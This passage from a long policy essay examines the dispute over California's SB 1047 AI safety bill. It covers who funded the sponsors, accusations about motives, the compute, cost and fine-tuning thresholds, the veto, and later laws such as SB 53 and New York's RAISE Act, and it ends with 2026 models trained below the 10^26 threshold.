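| April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support |
| October 2023 | $1,866,559 | General support for about one more year |

These grants total $12,485,288. Without the last one, they total $10.6 million, which may be where the figure of around $10 million came from.

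All four grants predate the bill, and all went to CAIS, the research charity, rather than to the Action Fund. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* (2023) calls the October award an "exit grant", meaning the funder was ending its support. The funder gave no reason. The award came one month after Wiener published his statement of intent, which would be an odd time to leave if the funder wanted to run a legislative campaign through CAIS.

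Even so, Open Philanthropy was helping to pay CAIS's running costs throughout the campaign, since a year of operating support from October 2023 would have lasted until about the time of the veto. During those months CAIS commissioned a poll, and Hendrycks, its director, was one of the bill's main advocates. Open Philanthropy also knew that it was paying for more than research. In 2022 it described CAIS's work as technical research and "field-building", which means drawing more people into the subject. Its descriptions of both general grants in 2023 add "advocacy".

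Open Philanthropy helped build one of the organisations behind the bill, and may well have made that organisation's sponsorship possible. The grant pages don't support the claim that it drove the campaign, because they list no grant for that purpose and give no sign that it had a say in the bill's text. The Action Fund's donors are harder to trace, because US law does not require groups of its type to publish their donors' names.

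The accusation also explains little about the other sponsors. Alexander, who cheerfully called his own side a "conspiracy", said that Economic Security California Action was not part of it. He said somebody had made a deal to put the group's CalCompute plan in the same bill as the safety rules. Such deals are ordinary coalition politics, and this one gave the group its own reason to campaign.

Supporters of the bill also questioned opponents' motives. Alexander quoted a complaint about Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress had cited her article against the bill, but neither they nor the article mentioned that she had founded a billion-dollar startup with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that campaigned hardest against SB 1047. Her interest in the outcome was at least as direct as Hendrycks's had been. Readers deserved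 to know about both interests, but the arguments about the bill have to be judged separately.

### The accusations after the veto

The argument about motives continued after the bill failed. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately questioned the good faith of AI safety groups. According to Zeff's TechCrunch article *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (2025), they alleged that some advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. The groups replied that Silicon Valley was trying to intimidate its critics.

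By then OpenAI had pursued its suspicions through its lawsuit with Musk, using the case to subpoena documents from nonprofits that had criticised it. One was Encode, formerly Encode Justice, which had three full-time employees. Nathan Calvin had moved there from the Action Fund and become its general counsel. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, reported on 10 October that Calvin had publicly accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine SB 53, California's new law on AI transparency.

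The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Encode had also criticised OpenAI's plan to restructure. Musk objected to the plan too, so OpenAI had some reason to ask whether he was paying for the criticism. Calvin partly conceded this in the thread that Mowshowitz quoted in *OpenAI #15*, writing that if OpenAI had only asked Encode about its funders and its contacts with Musk, one could perhaps call the request good faith. But a sheriff's deputy had also come to Calvin's home with a demand for his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Encode objected and did not hand them over.

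Calvin said of Musk, "He doesn't fund us, and we've never spoken to him." Calvin is an interested party, and his denial concerns Encode and SB 53, so it does not settle who gave money to the Action Fund in 2024. Still, he made it in public during a lawsuit in which OpenAI had a strong incentive to prove him wrong. The demand for messages with legislators is also hard to explain as a search for Musk's money, because bank records and correspondence with donors would have shown more directly whether he was a funder.

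By the autumn of 2026, AI companies were issuing stronger warnings about their own products and talking about slowing down together. Some commentators extended the capture theory to them and read this as a plot to have governments ban everybody else. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied that company leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts with no stake in the industry were just as worried. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 10% or higher. The survey is good evidence that people can hold such fears without being paid to, which critics had also doubted when they attacked the sponsors of SB 1047, but it doesn't show whether a particular company has asked for a rule that happens to suit it.

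CAIS has since made that charge itself, against Anthropic. On 18 November 2026, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges and of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reported that CAIS organised the statement. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), CAIS said only that it had "joined" the coalition. Hendrycks spoke of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

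The statement's signatories make it hard to portray CAIS as a front for the industry's leaders. They include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the open-source AI company Hugging Face. The signature of Babuschkin, the xAI co-founder whom Hendrycks had emailed in 2023, could suggest that Musk was involved, but Babuschkin was running a different company by then. The statement does not name the regulation it calls self-serving. According to Constantin, CAIS's other complaint was that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Wiener had accepted many of Anthropic's requests on SB 1047, and CAIS's own advocacy arm had continued to support the amended bill.

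## Whom the thresholds would have reached, from the startup dispute to 2026

While some critics questioned the sponsors' motives, others argued that the bill would reach far more developers than its supporters admitted. The most persistent was the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had investments in nearly a hundred AI developers. It argued that startups would soon cross the thresholds, that fine-tuning would make them liable, that regulators could move the thresholds, and that founders could go to jail. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions of the bill between 5 June and 22 August, and some of the firm's claims were true of one version and false of the next.

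### Startups and the $100 million line

In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview the firm published on 19 June, Anjney Midha (2024) predicted that models using far less than 10^26 FLOP would soon match those above that figure. He said the threshold "would quickly expand to cover many more models". He was right about efficiency, but efficiency gains narrow the reach of a fixed compute threshold. They would have widened the bill's reach only under the benchmark clause, which Wiener had removed two weeks earlier.

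*What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, on the sponsors' website, was inconsistent about which models the bill covered. One part listed the compute and cost tests as conditions a model had to meet together, while another still extended the bill to "other models with similar capabilities".

Midha's interviewer added that a Macintosh from the 1990s would have counted as a national security threat under the bill. This confuses a computer's speed with the total number of operations used to train a model. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a more careful comparison in a letter to Wiener on 2 August, noting that old export controls on supercomputers would now apply to smartphones. The letter gave the speed of an iPhone 14 as 15.8 trillion operations a second. At that rate, the phone would need about 200,000 years to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations.

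The letter also called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless", saying early-stage startups routinely spent more than that on training. As evidence, the firm said many startups had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. But the bill counted the computing cost of a single model, and the money a company raises also has to cover its other models, data and staff.

The firm then counted three existing models above 3×10^25 FLOP (GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1 405B) and expected the number of covered models to at least triple within a year. But 3×10^25 was the wrong threshold, because it applied only to people who fine-tuned a model that the bill already covered, and no such model existed. A new model had to pass 10^26. The firm's argument about the trend was better, since it cited an estimate that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Gibson Dunn's legal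 summary, *Regulating the Future* (2024), also put the best public models just below the threshold and expected the next generation to cross it. But the developers crossing it would be those spending more than $100 million on one model. The firm that counted the three models also appealed to Moore's law, the steady fall in the cost of computing, but this weakened its argument because cheaper computing would leave more models below the cost threshold.

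Midha asked whether the $100 million included salaries, data, human feedback or earlier training runs. The bill counted only the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at average cloud rates, so salaries and purchased data were excluded. It did not explain how to treat abandoned runs or experiments, so a developer near the threshold would have needed a lawyer's opinion on them.

Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund told 80,000 Hours that startups were not covered. The website's wording, that the "vast majority" of startups were not covered, was more accurate. Calvin acknowledged that some people in San Francisco call a $20 billion company a startup, but said that such a company could afford safety tests. He said compliance would cost a single-digit percentage of the cost of training, which would be $1 million to $9 million for a $100 million model.

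### Fine-tuning and altered copies

Few startups train large models from scratch, but many adapt models trained by others. Until June, the bill did not specify when responsibility for an altered model passed to the person who altered it. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) mostly faulted the bill's opponents, but counted this omission among the bill's real problems. Midha compared it to holding carmakers liable for accidents in cars that drivers had modified.

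Wiener and the legislature changed the rule three times.

| Version | When the fine-tuner became the responsible developer |
|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | Never |
| 5 June | Above 25% of the compute used to train the original |
| 20 June | At 3×10^25 FLOP or more |
| August | At 3×10^25 FLOP or more, if it also cost over $10 million |

The 25% rule fixed what Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, called the biggest problem with the earlier text. But it required the original developer to disclose enough about its training compute for others to work out the threshold. The fixed threshold of 3×10^25 operations removed that need. It also shifted responsibility sooner for the largest models, because 3×10^25 is 30% of the training compute of a 10^26 model but only 3% of that of a 10^27 model.

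Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below both figures. At six operations per parameter per token, a startup that fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of its own text uses 6 × (7×10^10) × 10^9 = 4.2×10^20 FLOP, about 1/71,000 of the 3×10^25 threshold. On a chip that performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the job costs a little under $600. To reach the threshold, the startup would need about 71 trillion tokens, several times what developers used to train the largest open models of 2024. The rule also applied only if the original was a covered model. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens was not covered, because its training uses only about 6×10^24 FLOP.

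In its August letter, Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs" and that anyone who modified a covered model would be subject to it. The first claim was literally true at the time, because the fine-tuning rule had a compute threshold but no cost threshold. The second was wrong, because the duties fell on "developers" and a person who fine-tuned a model below the compute threshold was not one. Brookings attributed the firm's mistake to a misreading of the definition of "developer".

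The original developer faced a more serious difficulty, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in June. Its analysts pointed out that OpenAI's models begin to change their behaviour after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. According to leaked specifications, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. Yet a developer would have had to guarantee the safety of copies that others had altered using nearly a third of the original compute. "It is not clear that this is possible," the analysts wrote. They proposed letting regulators revise the threshold later.

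This affected open models most, because anyone can download and retrain them. Calvin imagined a future version of Llama, Meta's open model, that could easily attack critical infrastructure and whose only safeguard could be removed cheaply. He thought Meta should bear some responsibility if someone removed the safeguard and caused a catastrophe. He also conceded that opponents could object in good faith, since companies like Meta might release less and the startups that build on their models would suffer. That indirect effect is the strongest form of the startup argument, and the thresholds for fine-tuners did not address it. Calvin replied that the best open model costing under $100 million would keep improving every year without ever being covered.

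The August amendments made the original developer liable only for harms that its model had caused or "materially enabled". Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that a developer would not be liable if the attacker could have built an equally dangerous model just as easily without the developer's model.

Wiener also clarified the shutdown rule. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist, had argued that it would kill open-source AI because nobody can switch off a model that others have downloaded. Calvin called that simply false. Brookings was less sure, because the June text applied the duty to altered or copied models only if they were "controlled by a developer" but set no such condition for the covered model itself. The final text applied the condition to both.

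The last fine-tuning rule contained what looks like a drafting mistake. Supporters summarised it as leaving the original developer responsible for any fine-tuned copy below the thresholds. But the enrolled bill, the version sent to the governor, defined such a copy as one fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 FLOP at a cost that "exceeds" $10 million. Read literally, the $600 copy was neither a covered model nor a derivative of one. A court would probably have followed the evident intention, since the bill provided for liberal construction. The original developer also still had to guard its own model against unsafe modification.

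### What regulators could move

The June text let the Frontier Model Division change both compute thresholds from 2027, but not the $100 million cost threshold, so no regulator could have extended the bill to a startup training its own model for less than that. The Assembly committee had written criteria for the Division's use of this power, which Andreessen Horowitz overlooked when it complained that the power came with "no requirements or guardrails".

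The firm's argument was stronger on fine-tuning, where no dollar figure limited how far the Division could lower the threshold. If the Division had lowered it to 10^22 FLOP, a startup could have become the responsible developer of an altered covered model by spending about $14,000, at the same $2 an hour. The text allowed this, although the Division would have had to justify it and nothing suggests that anyone planned it.

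The August amendments closed that gap with the $10 million minimum, which no agency could change. They also eliminated the Division and gave its power over the compute figures to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve any change to the figures. If the agency failed to act by January 2027, the original figures would stay in force.

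In *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz concluded that the agency could in practice raise the thresholds but not lower them. He expected that by 2027 the cost test alone would decide who was covered. The inability to lower the thresholds would have kept regulators from covering cheap but dangerous models, but it would also have given startups a firm guarantee.

### Jail

Y Combinator, the startup investor, warned in a letter that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse", according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*. About 140 AI startups signed the letter. Midha also spoke of founders risking jail.

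The bill still had its perjury clause at the time. But perjury in California means wilfully stating something one knows to be false, so an honest mistake about what a model might do would not count. Calvin said this repeatedly, and Brookings agreed, adding that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and even more rarely win a conviction.

In its August letter, Andreessen Horowitz acknowledged that perjury has to be wilful and raised a better objection. It argued that executives would have to swear to the size of risks nobody can measure, so their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, making the certificates useless. This was a reasonable criticism of the method, but it did not support the claim about failing to foresee misuse.

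After Wiener dropped the clause, the sponsors' campaign could say in the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* that the bill had no criminal penalties. Calvin's wording, "no new criminal liability", was more precise, because existing law on false documents would still have applied.

The same amendments limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Brookings thought this was the most significant change, because the attorney general could no longer seek penalties from a company for careless practice before anything went wrong. The enrolled bill also based the maximum penalties on computing costs alone, so a first violation involving a $100 million model could cost up to $10 million. Yearly audits would begin in 2026, two years earlier than under the June plan, but developers would no longer need an auditor's certificate before releasing a model.

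### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate approved the amended version the next day, each by about three to one. Governor Newsom vetoed it, but his objection was nearly the opposite of Andreessen Horowitz's. He wrote in his veto message that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting, and so applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions.

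Calvin had already told 80,000 Hours in August that the bill would miss some dangerous small models, and called the objection "quite fair". He argued that if anyone could build a dangerous model for $10,000, no state liability law would stop it from spreading. The bill targeted the expensive models whose developers a state could influence. That is a good answer for very cheap models, but not for a $50 million model, whose developer would be just as easy to find and sue.

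The sponsors did not use this argument in their joint release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*. Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble", Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the power of the technology industry, and Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice promised to continue. Only Wiener addressed the veto message itself. He said that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Wiener added that he would have welcomed the criticism while there was still time to amend the text.

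### The design in later laws

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's follow-up bill, SB 53. Two of SB 1047's sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, sponsored it along with the Secure AI Project, but the Action Fund did not.

SB 53 kept the 10^26 compute threshold but replaced the threshold for a model's cost with one for the company's revenue. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set the revenue threshold at $100 million a year to spare smaller startups, and the final law raised it to $500 million. According to the committee's final analysis, companies above both thresholds must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each model they release. A developer that passes only the compute threshold must publish a shorter report.

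The revenue test addresses the startup objection more directly than the cost test did, since a company knows its revenue and doesn't have to decide what counts as part of a training run. But unlike the cost test, it lets a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell avoid the heavier duties, however large its models. SB 53 also requires less of all the developers it covers. They must explain how they handle catastrophic risks, but the law sets no standard of care for handling them. The law also doesn't give regulators the power over thresholds that worried Andreessen Horowitz. The state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.

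New York's RAISE Act began closer to SB 1047. The version that its legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that took both more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million in computing costs to train. It also covered models trained to imitate a covered model, a technique called distillation, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. SB 1047 had no such provision. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it close to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue test.

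### The models of 2026

All these laws were based on the assumption that training the most capable models would take more than 10^26 operations. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published contrary figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10^26, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders' estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capability, though he still considered compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

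SB 1047 would have missed most of 2026's Claude models, because its 10^26 threshold would still have applied throughout the year. This is an inference, since nobody applied the bill to these models, but a fairly safe one. Anthropic might still have had duties for any larger model it trained, and some of its precautions, such as protection against theft, would presumably have helped the smaller models too. But the bill would not have required Anthropic to test or audit a model below the threshold, even if it was among the most capable in the world.

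Calvin had described the bill as a bet on very large, expensive systems. He expected efficiency to improve by a single-digit multiple each year, and said the bill would do little if efficiency suddenly improved 10,000-fold. The threshold failed without that large a jump, since a threefold gain each year compounds to ninefold in two years, enough to bring a model that once needed 5×10^26 operations well below 10^26.

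The dropped benchmark clause might have covered these models, since a model that advanced the frontier in 2026 would very probably have matched what a model trained with 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024. This too is inference, and a developer could have disputed it because hardly any models trained on that scale existed in 2024 for comparison.

However, the clause could also have covered smaller developers. By 2026 many of them could probably have matched the 2024 standard, some for $10 million or less, and Midha's warning about startups would then have come true. Only the exemption for harmless models, which the Assembly committee also removed in June, could have spared those developers.

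California's SB 53 has the same gap. It counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training, which makes the 10^26 threshold somewhat easier to reach. But it requires reports only for models above that threshold, so a company of Anthropic's size does not have to report on a frontier model below it. The Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to make its first recommendations on whether to change the definition.
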